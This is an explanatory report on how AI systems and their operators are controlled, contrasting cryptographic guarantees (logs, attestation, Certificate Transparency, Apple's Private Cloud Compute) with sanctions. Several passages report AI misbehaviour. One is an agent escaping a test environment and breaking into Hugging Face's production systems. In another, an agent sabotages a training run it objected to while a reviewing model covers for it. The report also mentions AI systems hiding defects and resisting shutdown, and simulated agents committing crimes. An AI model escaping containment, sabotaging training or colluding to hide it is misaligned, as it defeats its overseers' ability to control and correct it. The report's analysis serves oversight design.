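# Technical guarantees and human enforcement in controlling AI systems

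## What a technical guarantee can promise, and what sanctions add

A company that runs an AI service can stop its employees from reading customers' conversations in two ways. It can forbid them to do so and dismiss anyone who does, or it can run the service on servers that give employees no means of reading the conversations. The rule works as long as employees think breaking it isn't worth the risk. The servers block access regardless of what employees think, provided that the hardware works as its maker described and nobody has obtained a key they should not have.

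Companies, regulators and armed forces use both approaches to control AI systems and the people who run them. A limit like the one in the servers is a *technical guarantee*. It holds because of how engineers built the system, as long as stated assumptions about hardware, keys and access are true. *Enforcement* means detecting a breach of a rule and penalising the people or organisations responsible. The penalty is a *sanction*, such as a fine, a lost licence or prison. *Liability*, a legal duty to compensate someone who has suffered harm, can also make a breach expensive.

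Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, illustrates the difference with a speed limit and a password. A driver can exceed the limit and may be punished later, whereas someone without the password does not get in, so there is no breach to punish. Hicks also points out that a mechanism is secure only against an adversary with particular capabilities, under particular assumptions. Security engineers call a description of those capabilities and assumptions a threat model, and a guarantee without one is hard to assess.

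### The cryptographic tools

Most of the tools rely on the *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A laboratory that records the hash of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can recompute it later to check whether anyone has altered the weights.

A *digital signature* ties a message to a secret key. Only someone who has the key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 returns signatures with parts of its output, and the service rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. A valid signature shows which key was used to sign, but not whether the right person was using it.

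An *append-only log* is a record that people can add to but whose existing entries nobody can delete or alter unnoticed. In a common design, each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before, so altering a past record invalidates the later ones, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) explains. If someone rewrites Tuesday's entry, the hash stored in Wednesday's no longer matches. (Merkle trees, a branching arrangement of hashes, let outsiders check a very long log without reading all of it.) However, the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and normally has full access to it, could rewrite Tuesday's entry and then recompute every later hash. Nobody could detect this unless someone outside the organisation had kept an earlier hash to compare. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that a log kept in the operator's own domain may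 be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace, and still require everyone to trust the operator.

A *commitment* fixes a piece of data now so that its owner can reveal it later. The owner takes the data m, adds a long random string r, and publishes

C = H(r, m),

where H is a hash function. The scheme is *hiding* if C tells an observer nothing useful about m. That is the job of r: without it, anyone could hash likely values of m and compare, and if m were simply "yes" or "no", two attempts would settle the matter. It is *binding* if the owner cannot find a different pair, r′ and m′, that gives the same C. A developer might publish C on the day it settles a list of safety tests and a year later hand r and the list to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. Nothing in the mathematics obliges the developer to hand them over, or to have run the tests.

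*Key custody* concerns who holds a key and who can cause its use. With secret sharing, engineers divide a key into pieces so that, say, any two of three holders can use it together but none can use it alone. A company, its auditor and a regulator might each hold a piece of the key that signs new server software, so that the company couldn't release an update by itself. The arrangement fails if two holders collude or if anyone kept a copy of the whole key from before the split.

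A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor designed to hide data and code from the machine's operator. A hospital could use one to run a model over patient records in a rented data centre without showing the records to the data centre's administrators. *Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. The hospital's computer checks this statement and sends the records only if the software's hash is the one it expects. *AI Identity* (2026) ranks trusted execution environments as the most powerful tool for audit and attestation, partly because they can be checked without physical access to the machine. But the hospital has to trust the chip's maker, and trust that nobody with physical access has extracted the chip's signing key. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so someone must have read the program to know what it does.

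### Preventing an act, revealing it, proving a claim

Encryption stops an employee without the key from reading a file, while a log only reveals afterwards what somebody did. Other mechanisms prove a claim to a person who otherwise has no reason to believe it. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools with little supervision, should attach proof that its actions comply with a policy. Engineers write the policy as a logical formula and translate it into polynomial equations, and the agent's software produces a short proof that the action satisfies them. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation.

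The same tool can do more than one of these jobs, depending on how people use it. An agent's proofs are evidence if a bank merely files them, but they become a means of prevention if the bank refuses any payment without a valid proof. In both cases the proofs cover only the policy as written, so a payment can satisfy a badly drafted formula and still be one the policy was meant to stop.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its enforcement category includes both penalties and devices that block an act outright, such as chips that stop working without a current licence. In this report, such chips count as prevention, and enforcement means action taken against people who get round them.

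In one experiment, a record alone did little to prevent crime. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work, vote, steal, threaten and burn down buildings. With no controls, the agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. When every action became a signed entry in a permanent record but nobody used the record, the average was 8.7, but results varied so much across the three runs of each setup that the difference means little. When the software checked each entry and refused the criminal ones, there were no crimes in any of the eight runs, after 124 refused attempts. The refusals guaranteed that result, and the researchers designed parts of the system they were testing, but the comparison between signing and refusing is still fair.

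### Who the control has to stop

A guarantee that stops one adversary may do nothing against another, because they start from different positions.

| Adversary | Starts with | What a guarantee then depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | No legitimate access | Secret keys, and software without exploitable flaws |
| User | An account, and control over what goes into the system | Checks on the server, out of the user's reach |
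| Insider | Legitimate access, or the credentials of someone who has it | Narrow permissions, and approval by a second person |
| Operator | Its own software, logs and staff | Keys or log copies in outside hands |
| Owner of the hardware | The machine, and time alone with it | Physical protection, and inspection |
| AI system | Whatever tools and credentials its deployment includes | Permissions that the system cannot change |

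One organisation can occupy several rows, as cloud companies often do. Resources matter as well as position. Ansari separates commercial firms from well-funded private groups and from states, and argues that the sensible aim against states is hardware that shows tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is not achievable.

Logs most often fall short against a dishonest operator. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. While that host was honest, no crime occurred. Then they scripted it to cheat by letting its own agents' crimes through and erasing them from the log. Its agents committed 71 crimes this way over five runs, and the host upheld none of 42 complaints but all 55 of the false accusations it made against other organisations' agents. When every organisation checked every entry itself, the same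 cheats produced no crimes and no false convictions. Again, the design largely determined the outcome, since the rules gave the cheating organisation no say over its own agents' entries, and nobody tried to attack the record itself. The study does isolate the assumption that matters, which is about who holds the log.

The last row is the newest. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each step. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking and had weakened its tendency to refuse. So an AI system can be an adversary in the engineering sense while doing roughly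 what its makers asked.

### When a threat is enough

People who could break a rule often do not, and the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the standard account of why. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. In its simplest form, if a breach is worth g to the offender, the chance of detection is p and the sanction is S, the threat deters only if

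p × S > g.

The quantity g is the *bypass incentive*, what someone gains by getting round a control. Suppose that a firm would gain €10 million by training a model on data it had promised not to use, and that the fine is €50 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is €2.5 million, so the firm gains €7.5 million on average. A log that the firm cannot rewrite undetected might raise the chance to 50%. The expected fine would then be €25 million, and the breach would lose money on average. The firm breaks even at a 20% chance of detection. Without the log, the fine would have to exceed €200 million to make the breach unprofitable, and the firm may not have that much.

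Because the terms multiply, there is no deterrence if either one is zero. A perfect log does not deter a firm in a country where nobody can penalise it (S = 0), and nor does a billion-euro fine for a breach that nobody can detect.

The p in the formula depends on several steps all succeeding. *Distributed Security* (2026) requires of an accountable system that someone can detect misbehaviour, attribute it to a culprit, show evidence that third parties can verify, and impose a penalty. Cryptography is good at attribution and evidence but often does little for detection. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town of agents, an agent that threatened another gained 80 points of influence and lost 210 if a report was proven, but victims and witnesses reported only about one crime in three. Using signed records as proof doubled the expected penalty from about 34 points, with witnesses alone, to about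 69, which was still less than the 80 gained.

Firms can also lower p by avoiding detection. Hicks cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguishes avoiding detection, which one firm can do alone, from lobbying to reduce a sanction, which usually takes many firms acting together. The person who gains from a violation is not always the one who is fined. An employee who takes a bribe to copy data weighs the bribe against dismissal and prosecution, with little regard for the employer's fine.

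Research on people suggests that raising p deters more than raising S, although doubling either has the same effect on paper. The US National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), judges the chance of being caught a vastly stronger deterrent than the punishment, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, attributes the effect more narrowly to the certainty of apprehension. This evidence favours spending on detection over ever larger penalties, at least where the offender is a person. It concerns individuals, many of them facing prison, whereas a company with a legal department probably knows the size of the fine fairly well.

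### Why sanctions stop at people and firms

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions change what people do because people have bodies to lock up, property to take away and emotions such as fear or shame, and that an AI agent has none of these, at least as those words are normally understood. In *No One to Blame* (2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and called this condition "sanction incapacity". One engineering manager told them that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail."

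DeBardeleben thinks this is true but too simple. People do respond to an AI system's failures by retraining the model, restricting its tools or switching it off, but these are repairs to a component. A scientist who is tempted to loosen an error check so that a simulation will finish knows before deciding that they may face consequences for the shortcut. When an agent does the same task, the consequences fall on the laboratory afterwards. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

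One reply is that society treats every machine this way. The law holds an autopilot's maker and the airline responsible instead of punishing the autopilot, so they take care. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, and so, in effect, did the professor who told Nguyen and colleagues that the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. But liability affects the agent's next action only if the firm responds by setting permissions and checks beforehand; otherwise it only determines who pays for the harm.

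A bolder reply is that AI systems can be deterred. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties can work on an agent without fear or pain, as long as it behaves in ways that tend to bring about its goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) reports an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AIs with property rights would have something to lose, and so could be deterred as companies are. But the paper also notes that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and return under new credentials. A worse problem, raised by DeBardeleben, is that a system that cares about its own survival has a reason to hide its defects and resist shutdown.

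The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. In the version of the simulated town where agents could report crimes from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from signed records. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues also told the agents in the signed-records group that proof was certain, and that statement alone may have caused the difference. It is therefore reasonable to assume for now that sanctions do not deter current agents, but the evidence does not establish this as a general rule about AI systems.

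If an AI system could do serious damage before anyone reviewed its action, the limit should be built into the architecture, by withholding credentials from the system and requiring approvals it cannot give itself. DeBardeleben would scale these controls to the system's authority, with few for an assistant that only reads logs and many more for one that can change a simulation and submit it. A second AI model may be an unreliable approver. In simulated tests by Anthropic that he describes, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the model reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Sanctions can restrain an operator, which has money and a reputation to lose, provided that the evidence is kept where the operator cannot edit it.

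### Code as law

The idea that design can govern conduct is older than any of these systems. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) listed "architecture", the world as a person finds it, with law, social norms and the market as constraints on what people do. In a later essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he argued that code is the internet's architecture and regulates as law does. His example was the internet's basic protocols, which move data without identifying the sender. These protocols made anonymous speech hard for any government to police, even though nobody had passed a statute protecting it worldwide.

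The standard objection is that people write the code and can change it. Lessig made this point himself, and it alarmed him because companies were already adding ways to identify users and the public had no vote on them. Hicks draws on the legal theorist Laurence Diver to argue that code lacks, unless someone supplies them, the procedures that make a law legitimate beforehand and the remedies for people it wrongs. A person locked out by a program's mistake may have nobody to appeal to, unlike a person fined by a court's mistake.

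A company may be able to undo its own technical guarantee. If its servers keep staff out of customers' conversations, the company also writes the software on those servers, and a later version could let staff in. Attestation would show customers that the software had changed, if they checked, and splitting the signing key with an outsider would stop the company from making the change alone. If the outsider agrees to the change, or a government orders both of them to make it, customers must again rely on contracts and courts.

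## Certificate Transparency, a public log backed by expulsion

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a certificate to check that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs that record these certificates so that outsiders can look for false ones.

Certificate Transparency is a good first test of what a log can do because browsers have relied on it for about a decade, across most of the web, and the companies whose certificates it records have commercial reasons to play down their mistakes. Designers of AI systems also borrow from it. Apple, for example, lists the software of its private AI servers in a similar log.

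### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

A *certificate authority*, or CA, is an organisation that checks who controls a website's name and signs a certificate for it. The makers of browsers and operating systems each keep a list of trusted CAs, called a *root store*. A browser accepts a certificate if the signature leads back to a CA on its list. Any CA on the list can sign for any website, so a bank that chooses its own CA carefully is still at risk if another CA is careless.

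In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and soon used its keys to sign hundreds of false certificates, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) by Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites. Somebody used one of the certificates, for Google, to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks before the fraud came out but kept quiet. The fraud came out because Google's browser, Chrome, contained a list of Google's genuine keys and warned an Iranian user. Most other websites had no such protection. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and the company went bankrupt within a month.

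The signatures on the false certificates were mathematically valid, so they passed ordinary browser checks. Google also had no way to learn when a CA it had never dealt with signed a certificate in its name. Certificate Transparency addresses this second problem.

### How a certificate gets into the log

Before a CA issues a certificate, it normally sends a near-final version to several logs run by different organisations. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the entry within a fixed time, typically a day. The CA then puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. According to Cloudflare, many browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.

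That refusal makes the record nearly complete. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes this aim. If browsers and other clients refuse unlogged certificates, CAs effectively have to log everything they issue. A CA can still sign a certificate in secret, but it won't work in those browsers.

The log's operator doesn't judge whether a certificate is false, so a false one gets timestamps like any other, and browsers accept it until somebody notices and acts. The system prevents certificates from being used secretly, at least in browsers that check for the timestamps, but it relies on people to find false ones.

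The operator arranges the entries in a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose that a log holds four certificates with hashes h₁ to h₄. The operator computes

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any certificate changes the root. (In the real scheme, the input for a single entry and the input for a pair begin with different bytes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

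An *inclusion proof* shows that the log contains a particular certificate. A checker who has certificate 3 and the signed root asks for a proof, and the operator sends h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes certificate 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with that to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the certificate is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly find false values that lead to the same root.

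Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 960 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take about 34 gigabytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose that the log grows from four certificates to eight. The new root is

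R₈ = H(R₄, h₅₆₇₈),

where R₄ is the old root and h₅₆₇₈ covers the four new entries. The operator sends h₅₆₇₈, and anyone who kept R₄ can repeat the calculation. If the operator has altered certificate 2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree no longer produces R₄ and the check fails. The proof is a little longer when the old log's size is not a power of two, but for a log of a billion entries it never needs more than 31 hashes.

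These proofs establish that a log has kept its entries, but somebody still has to read the entries. *Monitors* are services that download every new entry and search for names their users care about. A bank can ask a monitor to report any certificate issued in its name, and the bank will know whether it ordered that certificate.

### When a log shows two histories

Both proofs depend on a root that the log's operator supplies, so a dishonest operator could keep two trees, each of which would pass every test on its own. The operator could show the victim's browser a tree that includes a false certificate and show monitors a tree that omits it.

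The way to catch this is to compare. If the browser and the monitor exchange the signed roots they received, and find two different roots for the same number of entries, the operator's own signatures prove the fraud. If the numbers of entries differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator will be unable to produce. Engineers call this exchange *gossip*. A broken promise leaves similar evidence. Anyone with a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and according to the IETF's draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log that cannot supply one has been operating incorrectly. (The IETF is the body that publishes internet standards.)

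Browsers do not normally ask for a proof while a page loads, because that would slow them down and asking the log directly would tell its operator which sites a person visits. The standard lets the check happen later, so the browser at first accepts the timestamps on trust. The two-log rule reduces this risk, since an attacker needs false promises from two logs. It does not help if both operators collude and nobody compares what they have signed.

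### Expulsions from the root stores

A false entry in a log has no consequences until somebody acts on it, and the people who run the root stores have the most power to act. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a CA may be removed for breaking Chrome's rules. An expelled CA can still sign certificates, but visitors to a site that uses one see a full-page warning, so few websites would want to buy one.

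| CA | Breach cited | Sanction in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symantec | Certificates issued without permission; poor supervision of partner firms | Withdrawal of trust, decided in 2017 and carried out in stages in 2018 |
| Entrust | Six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve | No trust in certificates first logged after 11 November 2024 |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Compliance failures, unmet promises, "loss of integrity" | The same, after 31 July 2025 |
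| Firmaprofesional | Seven CA certificates that broke a rule on separating website certificates from other kinds | The same, after 30 September 2026 |
| eMudhra | Eight predictable signing keys; unsatisfactory answers about how it handles keys | Keys blocked in October 2026, one root removed, the other cut off after 16 November 2026 |

The logs were most useful in the Symantec case. In 2015 Google's engineers found certificates in the logs for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, said they were tests. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more unauthorised certificates in the logs, and the inquiry that followed found that partner firms had been issuing certificates under Symantec's name without proper oversight. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor. DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust* says the company helped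 thousands of customers through the change in 2018.

The evidence against Entrust was more diffuse. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites publicly disclosed incident reports and names no attack. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. (Google later moved the date to November.) He may have been right that no customer was in danger, but Google's policy requires a CA's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. A CA that repeatedly promises improvements and doesn't make them can fail that test even if no certificate has been forged.

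The logs also made the sanction easier to use. Removing a large CA used to break every website that used its certificates, which gave browser makers a reason to hesitate. When Chrome removes a CA now, it rejects only certificates whose earliest log timestamp falls after a cut-off date. Those logged earlier keep working until they expire, which gives their owners time to find another supplier. The CA cannot avoid the cut-off by backdating new certificates, because the timestamp comes from the log.

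This power can affect even a national government. Google's 2025 post *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, on Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, lists the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, among the issuer names that Chrome would stop trusting by default.

Some removals are closer to routine administration than punishment. In July 2026 Chrome dropped three of DigiCert's roots under its requirement for separate website hierarchies, as DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* explains. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, violated the same requirement despite having told Chrome twice that it intended to comply. *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company's public incident report, also lists three unanswered requests from Chrome for feedback or a progress report. None of the seven offending certificates had been used to issue a certificate to a website.

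#### The eMudhra keys

The most serious recent case began with a failure that logs were not designed to catch. In April 2025 eMudhra, one of the few Indian CAs that major browsers trusted, generated eight signing keys with so little randomness that an outsider could work them out and forge a certificate for any website. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the flaw lasted 18 months and that two independent audits missed it.

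The sanction came quickly once a researcher reported the compromise on 17 October 2026. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys that day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Certificate Transparency probably offered some protection before then, because a forger would have had to log a false certificate to make it work in a browser that requires timestamps. Much other software doesn't require them. Many of these programs also have their own copies of the trusted list and needed separate updates, and at the end of October Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) was still tracking how much of the internet remained exposed.

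eMudhra announced within days that it would leave the business. Chrome went on to cut off its remaining root anyway. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that the company had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. The burden of proof was on the CA, which is the reverse of what a criminal court would require.

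#### Does the threat work?

A CA gains a little from most lapses, because revoking a faulty certificate on time annoys the customer using it and better procedures cost money. In Becker's formula, the logs raise the chance of detection and the browser makers set the penalty. But the same penalty hurts some firms far more than others. Expulsion put DigiNotar out of business, whereas eMudhra's chairman said publicly that certificates brought in only 1% of the company's revenue. Entrust lost the right to sign but kept some of its business, because it arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another CA, SSL.com, as Cloudflare noted at the time.

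It's hard to say how much expulsion deters CAs. New cases keep arriving, and Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post on that year's removals, complains that some CAs never learn. But nobody can count the lapses that CAs avoided because they had seen Symantec and Entrust expelled. Even if the threat deterred nobody, expulsion would still protect users in a way that a fine would not, since a CA outside the root store can no longer endanger them by default.

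Google runs both Chrome and a CA, Google Trust Services, which appears in Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*. Google can therefore expel its own competitors, which raises the question of who oversees the browser makers. CAs do get some of the procedure that Hicks found missing from code. Google usually publishes its reasons and gives notice, and it accepted Firmaprofesional's correction to Chrome's description of two certificates. But Google makes the final decision. India's technology ministry defended eMudhra and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", but the company still lost its place in Chrome. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public case file, links to reports that two Indian government websites would not load in Firefox.

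### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency depends on somebody reading the logs. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and millions of devices use it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission and put them in the public logs. Cloudflare did not react until September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first one was issued.

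Cloudflare was about as well placed to notice as anyone, since it operates a log and sells its customers a monitor. It admits to three failures. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare's staff could not have reviewed every alert by hand because the company manages so many names, and it had not built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it had also not switched on alerts for all its own names.

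The human channels failed too. A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. It responded on 3 September, only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list, stated that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare alerted Microsoft at 12:16 that day, and by 21:27 Microsoft was blocking the certificates. Fina finished revoking them the next morning.

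Fina said it had typed in the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not verify Fina's assurance that it had destroyed the matching keys. An attacker would also have needed to intercept the traffic of a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. The browser makers with the strictest records therefore could not punish Fina by expelling it, because they already excluded it.

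The discovery also depended on luck, because Fina happened to submit the certificates to the logs. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not check whether a certificate is in a log, so unlogged certificates would still have worked on some devices. The cryptography kept the evidence intact for a year and a half, but the evidence was of no use until someone looked at it.

### Could anyone expel an AI developer?

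Browser makers can punish CAs because a CA reaches the public only through software that a handful of companies control. They can also do it with little disruption, since a website can buy an equivalent certificate elsewhere. Firmaprofesional had moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform before Chrome's cut-off. Google can also use this position to change the technology itself. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to move away from CAs that use a common type of key.

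No organisation has comparable power over the large AI developers. Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from their app stores, but people could still use it in a browser, and businesses connect to models directly. Cloud companies could do developers more harm by refusing to rent them computers. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in leading AI developers and build their own models, so they are poorly placed to judge neutrally. Governments can ban products and fine companies, but only within their jurisdiction, and they rarely act on the day a researcher submits a report.

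An AI log would also be harder to keep complete. Browsers reject an unlogged certificate, but a model works just as well if its training run was never logged. European law requires certain logs, but someone still has to find out when a company has not kept them. Recipients could also refuse unlogged actions, as Chrome refuses certificates without timestamps, though each recipient's check would have a narrow reach. A bank that demanded a log receipt with each payment order, for example, would cover only the orders an AI agent sent to that bank.

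Somebody also has to recognise a false entry. Google could immediately recognise Symantec's certificates for google.com as false because it knew it had not ordered them. An outsider who reads that a laboratory tested a model on 3 March and the model passed has no similar knowledge to check the entry against. Many AI records also contain customers' conversations or trade secrets, so the public could not search them as Ayer and Zhang searched for certificates.

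The nearest substitute for a browser maker might be a group of large customers, such as hospitals or banks, that agreed to buy only from developers whose records appeared in an outside log. If the best available model came from a developer that didn't comply, a hospital in the group might have to use a worse one. Chrome mostly avoids this problem because a website that changes its CA gets a certificate that does the same job.

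## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the exclusion of its own staff

Some iPhone features need a larger AI model than the phone can run. Since 2024 Apple has sent that work to a server system called Private Cloud Compute, or PCC, and it claims that nobody but the user, not even its staff, can read the data sent there. PCC uses a public log much as Chrome does. A phone will not send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. But Apple makes the phone, writes the server's software and publishes the log, whereas Certificate Transparency divides the equivalent roles among organisations that have reason to watch each other.

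### Why the server has to read the request

A messaging service can pass on encrypted messages because only the sender and the recipient need the keys. An AI service is itself the recipient, and its model has to process the user's actual words. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem by letting a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted. In *PCC*, a 2024 commentary on Apple's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits judged it still too slow for large models in the cloud.

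A server has to hold a user's request in readable form, and in an ordinary data centre the administrators can get at it. Apple's announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how this can happen without bad intent. An engineer rescuing data during an outage may copy users' data along with the rest, or a machine that distributes traffic may record thousands of requests while someone looks for a fault. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access.

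### Apple's five requirements

*Stateless computation* means that a server may use a request only to answer it and may keep none of it afterwards. The software deletes the request after sending the answer. *Enforceable guarantees* means that technology, not a promise, must impose the limits. Apple therefore keeps the machines that distribute traffic outside the protected area and gives them only encrypted requests.

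*No privileged runtime access* removes the tools that administrators normally use in an emergency. PCC servers have no remote shell (a way to type commands into a distant machine), no debugging tools, and no general-purpose log. Only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the server. Trail of Bits pointed out that, as a result, Apple's engineers may not notice when users' requests drift away from what the model was trained on and its answers get worse.

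*Non-targetability* means that an attacker who has taken over one server should not be able to direct a particular person's requests to it. *Verifiable transparency* requires that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers in use run it.

### One request, from phone to server

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's client software to see how it handles requests such as summarising an email. On the Mac they tested, summaries went to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), while proofreading stayed on the device. The system chooses between the two without telling the user and has no setting to keep all processing local.

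The phone first has to show that it may use the service. Apple's identity service can identify the user, so it signs a token without seeing the token's contents (a *blind signature*), which prevents it from recognising the token later. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of single-use tokens and attaches one to each request.

PCC then selects a small group of candidate servers, and the phone checks an attestation from each. The phone confirms that the server has a valid certificate for its hardware and that the hash of its software matches a release in the public append-only log. If either check fails, the phone does not encrypt the request for that server, so the server cannot read it.

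The encrypted request travels through a relay run by an outside company. Apple uses Cloudflare and Fastly, according to the blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The relay receives the phone's IP address and hides it from Apple's servers, which decrypt the request. The relay itself cannot decrypt it. If the relay's operator and Apple shared their data, they could link the request to the address.

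| Key | Where it comes from | Who cannot reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request key | The user's phone | The relay, the traffic machines, and servers outside the chosen group |
| Server's decryption key | The server's Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chip | Apple's staff, including administrators |
| Storage key | The Secure Enclave, which makes a new one at each restart and never saves it | Everyone, after the next restart |
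| Software-signing key | Apple | Everyone except Apple |

Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers also limits what an attacker gains from a break-in. If PCC had 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 20 of them, someone who had taken over one server could open at most one request in 500. A person who sent five requests a day would expose one about every 100 days. The attacker could not choose which request to open, or tell who sent it unless the text identified the sender. An attacker seeking one politician's requests would therefore gain very little, though one willing to read anybody's would gain more.

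### What the critics found

Trail of Bits called the design excellent but objected that attestation gives users only limited assurance because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The company that PCC is supposed to protect users from therefore also decides which servers count as genuine. The firm also asked whether Apple would ever train models inside PCC. A trained model keeps traces of its training data, so this would break Apple's promise to retain nothing. Trail of Bits also doubted how much Apple, a secretive company, would let outsiders examine.

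Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published later in 2024, announced a detailed security guide, source code for some important components, and a research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac. Apple also offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $250,000 for a way to get at users' requests outside the protected area. Apple kept the keys. It had already promised to use requests only to answer them, and not for training, but outsiders can test that promise only by reading the software.

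Apple publishes the finished Private Cloud Compute programs, but they are hard to read. Dittmar and colleagues complain that Apple does not provide *reproducible builds*, which would let anyone compile the source code and get a program with the same hash. A researcher can therefore study the program that a server runs, or the part of the source code that Apple has released, but cannot prove that one came from the other.

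Dittmar and colleagues also found differences between the documents and the running service. Phones and Macs followed Apple's published protocol, and the model's answers showed no sign that it remembered earlier questions. But the servers accepted the same "one-time" token more than once and skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. The researchers also found a value that could link a user's requests, although Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request. None of these faults revealed what anyone had asked. The missing check is still awkward for Apple, because anyone who had read the source code would have believed it was running.

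Attestation does not show what a program does, even if the source code and the server match perfectly. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small demonstration around Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC so that Apple can certify them as genuine. They set up two servers of their own and put the software of both on an approved list. One server only processed photographs, while the other also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photograph, enough to rebuild a small version of it almost perfectly.

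Across 27 photographs, both servers passed every check and returned identical files. When the researchers removed the second server's software from the list, the client rejected that server, so the checks worked.

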